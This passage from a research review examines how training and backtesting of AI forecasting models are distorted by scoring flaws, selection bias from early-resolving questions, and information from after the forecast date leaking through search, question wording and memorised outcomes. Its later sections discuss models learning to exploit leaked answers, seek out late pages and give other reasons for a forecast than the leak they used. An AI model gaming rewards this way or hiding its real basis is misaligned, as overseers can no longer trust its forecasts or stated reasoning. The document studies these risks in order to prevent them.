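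Their discussion of extremizing is even more relevant to training. Extremizing means moving a group's combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. Researchers on the Good Judgment Project, a team in a US government forecasting tournament, found that this improved the score. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's scheduled period and no chance after that. Under the flawed score, raising the opening forecast from 60% to 75% reduces the expected penalty from 0.168 to 0.150. Under an ordinary Brier score, the same change raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2625.

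An algorithm tuned on the flawed score could therefore learn to extremize even when this makes the forecasts worse. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the project's results was small. Good Judgment told them it had pointed out the flaw during the tournament, but that other participants had voted against correcting it.

### Forecasters who prefer early rewards

A forecaster may give early outcomes extra weight even if the score doesn't. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on another site who was predicting whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. The forecaster expected a lot of points for a Yes, but a No would take years to resolve, and by then they probably wouldn't care about their forecasts.

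*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) proves that this kind of impatience makes strictly proper scores reward dishonest forecasts. In the two-day example, suppose the forecaster forecasts once, at the opening, and is rewarded as soon as the question resolves. If they value a day-one reward twice as much as the same reward on day two, the half of Yes outcomes that resolve on day one count double. The average weight is then 1.5 for Yes and 1 for No, so the best forecast is again 50%. If they value the earlier reward only 10% more, the best forecast is about 41%.

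Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect among 202 active Metaculus forecasters. They compared events with a fixed date, such as elections, with events that could happen at any time before a deadline. When the forecasters said 25%, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and the others 17.1%. The difference remained after Hoga and Lehmann compared forecasts made by the same person and adjusted for topic. For events that happened 70% of the time, the average forecast was about 70% if the date was fixed and 79% if the event could happen early.

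Impatience probably doesn't explain all of this. A forecaster who believes 70% would have to value the reward for a Yes about 60% more than the reward for a No to report 79%. That is a steep discount when the median forecast was only 118 days ahead.

Another possibility is that people overestimate how often things change. Hoga and Lehmann doubt that a psychological bias is responsible, because forecasts were too low on a limited set of questions that asked whether something would not happen. But people who expect too much change would also give forecasts that are too low on those questions.

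Score truncation doesn't solve the problem of impatience, since rewards still arrive sooner when a question resolves Yes. Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies and prefer withholding all rewards until a fixed date. This is hard with people, who may gain a reputation as soon as a forecast comes true, but easy for developers, who decide when to compute a model's reward.

### When training would have the same flaw

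Most of the training recipes score one forecast per question with a weight that doesn't depend on the outcome, so neither averaging nor time discounting distorts the reward. In a backtest, the developers already have the outcomes, and GRPO doesn't discount rewards for events that took longer to resolve.

The flaw could appear when a model forecasts the same question on several days. Treating each open day as a separate example with equal weight avoids it. In the two-day case, 40% of the day-one examples would then be Yes, which is the correct share. If developers instead give each question the same total weight, a question that resolves on day one puts all its weight on the opening forecast, while one that stays open splits its weight across both days. The best opening forecast then becomes 50% instead of 40%.

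FutureSim's score divides by the number of days each question was open. If that number depended on when the event happened, the score would favour answers that tend to resolve the question early. The answers to FutureSim's questions are names and places rather than Yes or No, but the weighting would work the same way.

The way developers choose forecast dates can also create the problem. Suppose they have 1,000 questions like the two-day example and set each forecast date at random, with equal chances of the start of day one or day two. About 100 questions will have resolved Yes before their forecast date. The developers can discard these questions, keep them or redraw their dates.

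If developers discard only the questions that have visibly resolved by the forecast date, the model loses nothing by forecasting honestly on the rest. On day one, 200 of the 500 questions eventually resolve Yes (40%), and on day two, 100 of the remaining 400 do (25%).

If developers keep forecast dates that fall after a question has resolved, the news may already contain the answer, so the model practises finding the answer rather than forecasting it. They could instead redraw each date until it falls before resolution. Consider a set of 1,000 questions in which 400 resolve Yes, 200 of them on day one, and each date drawn is equally likely to be the opening date or a later one. After redrawing, all 200 day-one events receive the opening date, along with 100 later Yes outcomes and 300 No outcomes. Half of the questions with the opening date then resolve Yes, so training rewards a forecast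 of 50% instead of 40%. Drawing the date between the opening and the actual resolution has the same effect.

Setting forecast dates by counting back from resolution can reveal even more about the answer. Afifi and colleagues set theirs 7 to 90 days before resolution. If a developer using that range counts back from the day the event happened instead of from the deadline, a question whose deadline is 120 days after the forecast date can only be in the dataset because it resolved early. The model could then answer Yes without reading any news.

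### Questions missing from the dataset

The choice of questions can create a much larger distortion than the score. Suppose a developer has 100 questions, each open for thirty days. Thirty of the events will happen, at evenly spread times, and seventy won't. After ten days, ten questions have resolved, all Yes. None of the other ninety can resolve No until day thirty.

If the developer trains on the resolved questions, the reward favours a forecast of 100% every time. The score is strictly proper and all ten outcomes are correct, but the dataset leaves out every No outcome. A live training run that ended after ten days would have the same problem, because it would never receive the rewards for No.

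A real dataset would contain questions of different ages. Suppose the developer collects the data on February 15 from three such sets of 100 questions, which opened on January 16, January 26 and February 5:

| Opened | Deadline | Resolved Yes by February 15 | Resolved No by February 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 16 | February 15 | 30 | 70 |
| January 26 | February 25 | 20 | 0 |
| February 5 | March 7 | 10 | 0 |

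Of the 130 resolved questions in the dataset, 60 (46%) resolved Yes, although only 30% of the original questions will ever resolve Yes. A model that ignores the dates does best by forecasting 46% on average. A model that uses the dates can do much better by forecasting 100% whenever the deadline is after February 15.

Training could teach the model that questions with later deadlines always resolve Yes, since no example contradicts the rule. The model could learn this without knowing when the developer collected the data. On live questions, it would then be overconfident about distant events instead of hedging.

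Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured how much these questions matter on Metaculus. Of the dataset's 2,018 questions that had resolved by August 2024, only 35 had deadlines after that date, such as one about whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 11, 2026. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of Yes by 1.47 percentage points for a given forecast.

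Lehmann also simulated a forecaster whose probabilities were all correct, using 100,000 events. While some deadlines were still in the future, the probabilities looked too low. The same bias can make a model that forecasts too high look well calibrated, because the dataset contains too many Yes outcomes. A developer who trains and tests on datasets with this bias might therefore not notice that the model's forecasts are too high.

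### Logical leakage and how to remove it

This selection effect is a form of logical leakage, and it can also favor the answer No. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. The answer could become No on any day, but it could not become Yes until 2026. A forecaster that knows it is being tested in 2025 can therefore answer No without considering her health.

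They found such questions in two published datasets. Halawi and colleagues had collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one about whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of these questions had resolved early and so required no forecasting. The figure was at least 10% in the dataset that Tao and colleagues built from questions resolved by August 2024.

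These shares are large enough to affect a comparison between models. Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 40% on each of these questions, but a model has noticed the pattern and correctly answers 100%. Its Brier score on each question is 0 instead of 0.36. That would improve its average score by 0.014 if such questions made up 3.8% of the test, and by 0.036 if they made up 10%. For comparison, training improved the Brier score in the Polymarket experiment by 0.025.

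Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible outcome could have been verified by the time of the test. For deadline questions, this means checking that the deadline has passed. In the February example, the developer would keep the 100 questions that opened on January 16 and drop the other 30, even though their answers are known and correct.

The check has to use the original deadline. If a website replaces the deadline with the actual closing date when a question resolves early, every resolved question will seem to have expired.

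But developers then lose some of their most recent questions, and those with distant deadlines take longest to become usable. Recent questions are already scarce for backtesting, which requires events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Paleka and colleagues note that the period after the cutoff is shrinking as companies release models closer to their cutoffs.

Lehmann suggests asking for a probability distribution over when the event will happen, so that developers can use questions before they expire. A developer can then score the probability that the event happens by the day of data collection. In the example with 100 questions, the developer would ask on the first day how likely each event was to happen within ten days. After ten days, all 100 questions would have an answer, 10 Yes and 90 No, so the developer wouldn't have to discard any.

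### How the training recipes treat early resolution

In their Polymarket experiment, Turtel and colleagues applied the recommended filter to their test set. They kept only questions whose original closing date had passed when they built the dataset, so that selecting resolved questions wouldn't reveal the answers. They don't describe a similar filter for the 10,000 training questions.

If the training set contained early Yes outcomes without the matching No outcomes, the model may have learned to overestimate the probability of Yes. This bias would have worsened its score on the filtered test, so it can't explain the improvement that Turtel and colleagues report, though it could have made the improvement smaller.

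They drew forecast dates up to the scheduled close, which avoided the distortion that comes from using the actual resolution date. But if a question resolved early, a forecast date could still fall after the resolution. Their check for leaked headlines in the test set might not have caught these cases, because an article about an event that had happened by the forecast date isn't a leak from the future.

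Mantic's training set is more exposed because it consists entirely of deadline questions. Mantic doesn't say in its post for Thinking Machines how it treated questions that resolved early, whether every deadline had passed, or what share of the training questions resolved Yes. Each question has only one forecast date, so the averaging flaw doesn't arise, but the selection of questions could still have favoured those that resolved Yes.

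Mantic's test results make a severe bias towards Yes unlikely, although a mild one could have gone unnoticed. In the Metaculus tournament before the one Mantic used for testing, only 18.8% of comparable questions resolved Yes. A model that had learned to expect Yes too often would probably have lost points, but training raised the model's score. Mantic could also use Lehmann's method to score questions that are still open, since its model already produces a distribution over event dates.

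Mantic says its method for generating questions is similar to the one in *Future-as-Label*, where Turtel and colleagues computed rewards once events had resolved. Developers who look up outcomes before the deadline can confirm a Yes but not a No, so they need to wait until it passes, or the lookup itself will create the bias.

*FutureWorld* largely avoids early resolution because its training questions should resolve the day after the forecast. Its system collects forecasts at 20:00 and looks for the answers at 20:30 the next day. If it can't find an answer, it drops the question. Over five days, it dropped an average of 35.65% of questions.

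Whether this biases the reward depends on which answers are missing. In the extreme case where every missing answer was No, a true Yes rate of 30% would appear as 47% in the remaining questions. Many of the questions concern things like the next day's temperature, where a late report is unlikely to depend on the answer. But a website may take longer to confirm that something hasn't happened than to report that it has, and *FutureWorld* doesn't give the share of Yes outcomes among the dropped questions. Checking again a few days later would recover some of the missing answers and show whether they differ from the rest.

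### Whether models learn the shortcut

None of these papers measures whether training teaches a model to exploit early resolution. Hoga and Lehmann studied people, Lehmann studied people's forecasts and a simulation, and Paleka and colleagues counted questions that a model could exploit.

The nearest evidence comes from a small experiment by Paleka and colleagues. They trained DeBERTa, a 2021 language model, to predict answers from the question text alone. They balanced the Yes and No answers so that guessing would be right half the time. The model was right on 55% of Metaculus questions and 59% of Manifold questions. Without access to news, it must have used patterns in the questions, but these could have involved topics or wording instead of deadlines.

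A simple, direct test would be to give a trained model the same question with a series of deadlines, some before and some after the date when the developers collected the training data. An honest forecast should rise gradually as the deadline gets later, since the event has more time to happen. A sudden jump at the collection date would suggest that the model had learned which questions could be in the dataset.

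Researchers could also train two copies of a model, one on all resolved questions and one only on questions whose deadlines had passed, and compare them on a test set in which every deadline had passed. If the copy trained on all resolved questions gave probabilities that were too high, especially for distant deadlines, the extra questions would probably be the cause. The comparison would measure the harm to the forecasts even if the model had learned only a general tendency to expect Yes.

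## How later information reaches a forecaster placed in the past

In a backtest, information from after the forecast date already exists, and it can reach the model through the wording of the question, the pages the model retrieves, or its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model remembers. A model can exploit early resolution without any of this information.

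### Questions written after the event

Newspapers mostly report things that happened. They will report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. A language model that turns articles into yes-or-no questions will therefore write too many whose answer is yes, unless developers correct for this.

Such questions also contain details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. Paleka and colleagues give examples from a dataset that Dai and colleagues generated from daily news. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on one particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. In advance, the probability of such a specific event is close to zero. But anyone who knows that the questions were generated from news can guess that a newspaper reported it. The answer was Yes, so the Brier penalty is 0.98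 for a forecast of 1% and only 0.01 for a forecast of 90%. Training on many questions like this would reward a model for treating odd details as evidence of a Yes.

Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in Dai and colleagues' dataset are overly specific, though they call this judgment subjective. Their test of DeBERTa, a small language model, gives firmer evidence. DeBERTa did little better than guessing on Metaculus and Manifold questions, but it was right more than 80% of the time on a balanced set of Dai and colleagues' yes-or-no questions. On questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%, its accuracy was 80%. Regenerating the questions with a newer language model and better prompts only lowered this to 55%.

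Developers can add slightly altered questions that resolve the other way. This reduces the excess of Yes answers, but Paleka and colleagues found that the questions remained too specific.

Other questions never get written. If a company shuts down early in 2025, newspapers soon stop covering it, so a model that writes questions from later articles is unlikely to ask about the company's third-quarter revenue. That question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the answer would have been zero. A model trained on the remaining questions could underestimate how often companies fail.

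### When the answer became knowable

The article a question is based on may appear long after the answer became public. Goel and colleagues ran into this problem while building FutureSim. One of their candidate questions asked which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a meeting about measles on April 13, 2026. The organization had already named Mexico on January 16.

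Goel and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 web search and asked it to find the earliest date when someone could have inferred the answer. It chose November 11, 2025. Canada had just lost its measles-free status, and the United States and Mexico were the two remaining countries approaching twelve months of local transmission, the threshold for losing that status.

They used this method to move each question's resolution date back to the first day on which the answer was certain. They discarded questions whose answers were available before January 1, 2026, including the one about measles. They dropped questions that models could confidently answer from material up to June 2025. Finally, they dropped questions that models still got wrong in April 2026 with full web access, because the recorded answers might be wrong. More than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles yielded 330 questions.

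The method relies on a model to pick the date, and because that model can look up the outcome, the earlier evidence may seem more conclusive than it was. A date that is too late does more harm than one that is too early, because it leaves the question open after the answer is in the news. If the date is too early, the developers only lose a usable question or stop scoring it too soon.

### What date-filtered search lets through

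Developers who let a model search during a backtest often rely on the search engine's date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, and the researchers ran them on Google, restricted to pages from before the question opened. Google returned 38,879 pages, about 100 per question. DuckDuckGo returned another 34,454 pages for 389 of the questions.

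The language model gpt-oss-120b graded each page by how much its later information would help a forecaster:

- 0: no later information, or none that matters
- 1: related to the topic but no help
- 2: a weak hint
- 3: a strong clue, or part of the answer
- 4: the answer itself

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page graded 2 or higher | 94.1% | 96.1% |
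| Questions with at least one page graded 3 or higher | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page graded 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The question-level figures depend on how many pages the researchers fetched, because a question counts even if only one page in a hundred is revealing. A model that reads only five pages may never see that page.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, ran a test closer to what a forecasting agent does. In September 2026 they recorded what four search services returned for prediction-market questions that were still open. After the outcomes were known, they reran two of the queries for each of 60 questions, using the date filters that three of the services offer. Each question had only 12 to 16 results. Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast from them:

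| Search results | Questions whose outcome the results all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded live | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, date-filtered afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date-filtered afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, date-filtered afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% for live results is mostly facts that were already public and false alarms from the model that checked for leaks. The improvement with Serper was not statistically significant. Of the 60 questions, 44 were about sports and culture, where final scores are easy to find, so leaks may be less common in other fields.

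These leaks appeared within about two months. In El Lahib and colleagues' audit, 46% of Google pages contained later information for questions opened in 2021, compared with 27% for those opened in 2025, probably because older pages have had longer to change. Using recent questions therefore reduces these leaks but doesn't eliminate them.

El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much the leaks helped. They had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one page that gave away the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages (an average of 73.5 per question), and 0.108 with pages graded 3 or 4. In this experiment, search helped only when it returned pages with leaks. The average benefit would be smaller over a set that included questions without a revealing page.

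Using only the pages graded 4 gave a slightly worse score, 0.129. El Lahib and colleagues think the pages graded 3 helped the model confirm what it had read, but with 93 questions the difference could also be chance.

They acknowledge that using gpt-oss-120b as both judge and forecaster could exaggerate the gap between leaking and clean pages. If the model read too much into a page, it would grade the page as a leak and then also rely on it when forecasting. As a check, two people graded 134 of the pages. The model's grades matched theirs 76% of the time, counting grades 0 and 1 as equal, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

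### How old pages come to contain new facts

El Lahib and colleagues identify four mechanisms. The simplest is that websites update old pages. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google's filtered results included a missile database from 2017 whose editors had added launches through 2023.

For the same question, Google returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing new, but the page also listed related articles, one of which mentioned a launch in December 2023.

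The date on a page can also be wrong. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, one page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. Developers who double-check the search engine by reading the date on the page would still have accepted this page.

The fourth mechanism is an informative omission. A question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The results included a CNN timeline of the two countries' conflicts from 1951 to 2025, which listed no war. A model could reasonably infer that the answer was No.

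Date rules that are strict enough to drop undated pages lose most of the evidence, because most pages have no date. Tao, Li and Fan found a date on only 36.8% of the documents they collected, and 6.7% of those dates were later than the day of the search. Some of the documents with later dates were previews of sports matches that carried the date of the match, and the publisher later replaced the text with the result. A filter that keeps undated pages retains more evidence but lets later information through. Exa's filter kept undated pages, which made up 61% of its results.

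Some pages have no single correct date. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of Yahoo Finance's table of past share prices, which has an old date in the search index but gains a new row every trading day. They asked GPT-5.4 for the highest price of Apple's shares on January 23, 2026. With unrestricted search, it gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three attempts. When they filtered out leaks, its answers ranged from $250.90 to $252.40.

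Goel and colleagues found a similar leak when they tried the Brave search service in FutureSim. The agent had to forecast which country the silver medallist in the women's downhill at the 2026 Winter Olympics would represent. On the simulated date of January 30, it searched for pages from January 1 to 30. Brave returned a fan-written wiki page dated January 9, whose snippet named all three medallists in the February 8 race, including Germany's Emma Aicher in second place. Goel and colleagues therefore replaced live search with stored news articles.

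### Ranking with hindsight

Search can leak information even if every page it returns is old and unchanged. Google ranks pages from 2018 with today's algorithms, which reflect what people have cared about since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A search for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works. By contrast, a search for "June 18" returned nothing about the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on that day in 1815.

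These examples are only suggestive, since nobody knows what Google would have returned at the time. If the effect is real, it is hard to filter out, because none of the text on the page was written after the forecast date. A forecaster placed in 2018 and asked where the next pandemic might begin would get a hint from the order of the search results alone.

Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a simple word-matching method or an older language model. Goel and colleagues ranked them with a language model that had finished training in mid-2025, before their simulation began. Tao, Li and Fan point out that storing the pages in advance isn't enough to keep out later information if a current search engine still ranks them.

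### Filters that read the pages

Developers can also have a language model read each result and remove leaks before the forecaster sees them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that combines such a filter with a date limit on searches, data tools that return nothing from after the forecast date, and a block on pages that settle the question, such as the prediction market itself.

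Chai, Zheng and colleagues filter out search results that give away the answer or show a date after the cutoff. They tested five models on 61 past questions. The models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 with unrestricted search, and between 23 and 35 with the filter.

The filter also removes legitimate evidence, so leaks don't explain all of that drop. The filter is a language model that is given the correct answer, and Chai, Zheng and colleagues designed it to block anything doubtful. For a question about whether the film *Bugonia* would be nominated for the Best Picture Oscar, it wrongly blocked *Variety*'s predictions from two days before the announcement.

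This kind of error can bias the evidence that remains. The filter is more likely to remove an article that predicts the outcome correctly than one that gets it wrong, because the correct prediction looks more like a leak. If developers used such a filter in training, the remaining expert predictions would be wrong unusually often, and the model would learn to give expert predictions too little weight. This follows from the filter's design, but Chai, Zheng and colleagues did not train a model with it.

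Paleka and colleagues describe an error in the opposite direction. If an article originally suggested the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, the filter removes the corrected article. The forecaster then never sees the misleading version it would have read at the time, so its score is too good.

Filters also miss leaks. In one question, Chai, Zheng and colleagues asked which film would top the latest weekly US box office chart on March 19, 2026. A search result was dated April 2019, but its snippet listed *Hoppers* first for the weekend of March 13–15, 2026. The filter let the result through. Recognizing it as the answer required taking into account that the weekly chart reflects the previous weekend.

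### What the model already remembers

Filtering pages doesn't help if the model learned the outcome in its original training. Asking only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff is an imperfect safeguard, because companies publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to help developers design backtests. A cutoff may also apply only to the main body of training text and not to the human feedback that companies collect afterwards.

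Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly gave the date as November 15. The date may have been a guess rather than a leak, because in October newspapers had already discussed a November visit. The test still shows that a model's denials are poor evidence of what it learned in training.

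The model's release date is a safer limit, since the weights don't normally change after that. Paleka and colleagues suggest that leaving a few months after the stated cutoff may be enough in practice. Either choice leaves developers with fewer questions. But the release date offers no protection if a company later adds news to the instructions that accompany every conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned President Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

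### Tests for remembered outcomes

One way to detect remembered outcomes is to ask a model to predict events that the supplied text cannot reveal. Success suggests that the model has information from elsewhere. Sarkar and Vafa (2025) used this test in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* and found evidence of such information when models predicted election winners from candidates' biographies and predicted companies' risk factors from earnings calls.

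Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test memory more directly. They give a model a company's name and a date, with no news, and ask whether its share price rose or fell that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure of recall is

lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a large government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date, Llama-3.3-70B assigned "up" a probability of 99.99%. Across all companies, the average propensity was clearly above zero for years covered by the training data and fell almost to zero in the year after the model's December 2023 cutoff.

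A high propensity doesn't prove that the model uses its memory when it forecasts, so Gao and colleagues checked whether forecasts based on news headlines predicted share prices better when the propensity was high. An increase of one standard deviation in the propensity made the link between these forecasts and returns about a third stronger. For forecasts of companies' investment, the link was about 12% stronger.

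Neither effect was significant after the cutoff, which Gao and colleagues take as further evidence that memory was responsible. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the propensity was close to zero for almost every company in that period, leaving little variation with which to detect an effect.

Many developers use a simpler check for leakage, comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this can't separate memory of outcomes from legitimate knowledge. A model has more information about the world just before its cutoff than a year later, so questions near the cutoff should be easier even if nothing has leaked. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the earlier half, which the usual check would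 treat as leakage.

Zhang and Stadie also calculate how much a partial memory of the outcome improves a forecaster's score. They assume that the memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the actual outcome. The error shrinks to 1 − w of its original size, so the Brier penalty shrinks to (1 − w)² of its original size. If the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, the penalty is 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway, to 70%, reduces the penalty to 0.09, which is three quarters of the reduction that a full memory would give. For a given w, the reduction is largest when the outcome was surprising, because the honest forecast's penalty is then largest.

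To test their methods, researchers continued training two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on text that included invented news documents about 988 forecasting questions. Both copies saw the same text, except that the documents stated the outcomes for the first copy and omitted them for the second. A single document about a question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. On questions with no documents, the two copies scored about the same.

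Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage among commercial models, in GPT-5.5. Its advantage over forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had made live was 0.078 greater on questions that resolved in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than on those that resolved in the 90 days after. Only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller difference that was not significant. They found no significant leakage in five other models, but those tests could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.05 to 0.10.

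### Training questions that reveal one another's answers

Training on forecasting questions can itself store outcomes in a model's weights. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model trained first on who will win an election and then on who will win the primaries. The first question rewards the model for predicting the eventual winner, who must also have won a primary, so the model can do well on the second question by using what it learned from the first.

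Sorting the questions by resolution date prevents this particular leak, because the primaries then come first, but it also shortens the period over which the model has to forecast. Suppose one question asks, as of January 20, whether the United States and India will sign a trade agreement by April 30. If the developers sort thousands of questions by resolution date, the model will have trained on events up to April 29 before it reaches this one. The prompt contains only news up to January 20, but the weights may reflect the tariff cut in February and everything that followed, so the model practices forecasting one day ahead instead of 100.

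To avoid this completely, developers would have to use only questions whose forecast dates fall after every previously used question has resolved. With 90-day horizons, that would allow only about four rounds of questions a year.

Paleka and colleagues do not measure the size of the effect. It may be small when a model trains on each question only once, because each reward carries little information about what happened. But Turtel and colleagues found severe overfitting when they repeated questions in their Polymarket experiment, which suggests the weights retain some answers.

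### Checking the reasons behind a forecast

The tests for remembered outcomes detect leakage across many questions. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for it in a single forecast by examining the reasons the model gives. They use language models and web search to split the reasoning into claims and find out when each became public, and they count any claim that became public after the forecast date as a leak.

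Some leaked claims have little effect on the forecast, so Zhang and colleagues also measure how much each one matters. They have the model forecast repeatedly from different subsets of the claims. A claim's Shapley value, φ, is the average change in the forecast's score when that claim is added. The leakage rate is

leakage rate = sum of |φ| over leaked claims ÷ sum of |φ| over all claims

If three claims have values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first is leaked, the rate is 0.2/0.4, or 50%.

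In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had to forecast, as of September 1, 2018, whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Of its seven claims, three described events in August, such as the tweet itself, and three concerned Musk's settlement with the US financial regulator, which the model dated to late August although it took place on September 29. The seventh mentioned the $20 million fine. The leakage rate was 46%. A check that relied on the model's dates would have missed the three claims about the settlement.

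Zhang and colleagues then built TimeSPEC, a system that tries to prevent such leaks. The model searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast. The system then checks the date of each claim, running another search if necessary. If it finds leaks, the model searches again and writes a new draft. The final forecast uses only claims that passed the check.

They compared TimeSPEC with simpler methods on 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs and 827 that resolved afterwards. These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B:

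| Method | Leakage rate, before cutoff | Brier score, before cutoff | Leakage rate, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to use later information | 5.2% | 0.195 | 0.6% |
| Claim checks, no search | 1.6% | 0.201 | 0.5% |
| Date-filtered search, no claim checks | 13.1% | 0.146 | 16.7% |
| TimeSPEC: search and claim checks | 1.8% | 0.161 | 3.7% |

The last column separates search from memory, because the models could not remember outcomes from after their cutoffs. The 16.7% must therefore come almost entirely from search. The other two models, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, had similar rates of 17.0% and 18.5%.

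Zhang and colleagues conclude that search and claim checks are both necessary. The Qwen results support this, since TimeSPEC kept most of the improvement from search with far less leakage. For Claude, however, claim checks without search did just as well on questions from before the cutoff. The leakage rate was 0.8% with either method, and the Brier scores were 0.160 without search and 0.161 with it.

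The method also takes a lot of computation, because measuring the influence of the claims behind one forecast can require up to 1,200 further forecasts. It is therefore better suited to checking a sample of forecasts than to computing rewards in training.

A more basic limitation is that the leakage rate measures leakage only in the reasons a model writes down. TimeSPEC restricts what goes into the final prompt, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this blocks leaked information without removing it from the model's weights.

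One of their tests shows that a small leak can be enough to affect a forecast. They asked Qwen3.5-35B to rank five healthcare companies by their share returns over the six months from December 1, 2019, before anyone outside China had heard of COVID-19. They told the model to use only information from before that date, but it ranked all five correctly and cited the pandemic and Moderna's vaccine as reasons. Claim checks without search removed the most explicit leaks but missed two claims that read like general remarks about the market, one about Moderna's share price in January 2020 and one about vaccine development. The model still ranked Moderna first, and its ranking changed only in the order of two other companies.

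## Whether training teaches models to use leaked answers

A model trained on backtests will sometimes see the answer before it forecasts. Training could then teach it to rely on leaked answers in its prompt, or to search in ways that turn up pages from after the forecast date. It could also teach the model to use a leak while giving other reasons for its forecast.

A good score on a test with leaked answers doesn't show that training taught a model to use them, because models use leaks without being taught to. In the test by El Lahib and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b had no forecasting training, yet pages that revealed the answer cut its Brier score by more than half. To show that training had an effect, researchers would have to compare the trained model with the model it started from, and preferably also with a copy trained on questions without leaks.

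| Behaviour | What to measure | What would point to training |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on a leak in the prompt | How far a late article moves the forecast | It moves the trained model's forecast further than the untrained model's, while an ordinary article doesn't |
| Searching for late pages | Queries and pages opened, using the same leaky search tool | A copy trained with leaky search finds more late pages than a copy trained with clean search |
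| Giving other reasons | How often the reasoning mentions a late article that moved the forecast | The model mentions such articles less often after training |

### What a leaked answer is worth

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for making the best use of all the information it sees, regardless of that information's date. If the legitimate evidence supports a probability of q, an honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of q(1 − q). A model that has read the outcome can forecast 0% or 100% and incur no penalty, so the leak reduces its expected penalty by q(1 − q).

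At q = 70%, the saving is 0.21. If 5% of questions have such a leak, the average penalty falls by 0.05 × 0.21, or about 0.01, with no gain in forecasting skill. For comparison, reinforcement learning improved the Brier score of Chai and colleagues' system by 0.015. Under the log score, the same leak saves 0.61 on each affected question, or about 0.03 averaged over all questions.

A leak can greatly reduce the expected penalty even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose a late page gives the right outcome nine times out of ten. The best forecast is then about 95% if the page reports a Yes and 21% if it reports a No, and the expected penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.084.

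A model can also benefit from a leaked answer without relying on it completely. Under Zhang and Stadie's formula for remembered outcomes, moving the forecast 30% of the way towards the answer gives 51% of the improvement in score that moving it all the way would give. Training would therefore reward even a slight tendency to use leaks. Ye and colleagues' proof about strictly proper scores doesn't address this problem because it assumes that no outcomes leak.

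However, training can have little effect even when using leaks earns a large reward. If an untrained model finds the leaked answer and forecasts 97% on every attempt, GRPO has no difference in reward to reinforce, so questions with obvious leaks may mostly be wasted. Training has more effect when the leak is subtle and only some attempts pick up on it.

A model that learns from leaks may learn a general habit, such as trusting whichever article is newest or sounds most certain. This would make its forecasts worse on live questions, where a confident article is only somebody's prediction. Models may already tend to do this. In ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues found that 92–95% of the items that models cited first appeared in the most recent round of searches. Favouring recent results is often sensible, since new evidence tends to be better, but it also makes a model more likely to rely on leaks.

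### Which models could learn to look for leaks

Only models that search, such as those of Afifi and colleagues and of Chai and colleagues, could learn to look for late pages. When developers supply all the evidence, the model makes no searches for training to reinforce, but it can still learn to rely on leaks in its prompt and to leave them out of the reasons it gives.

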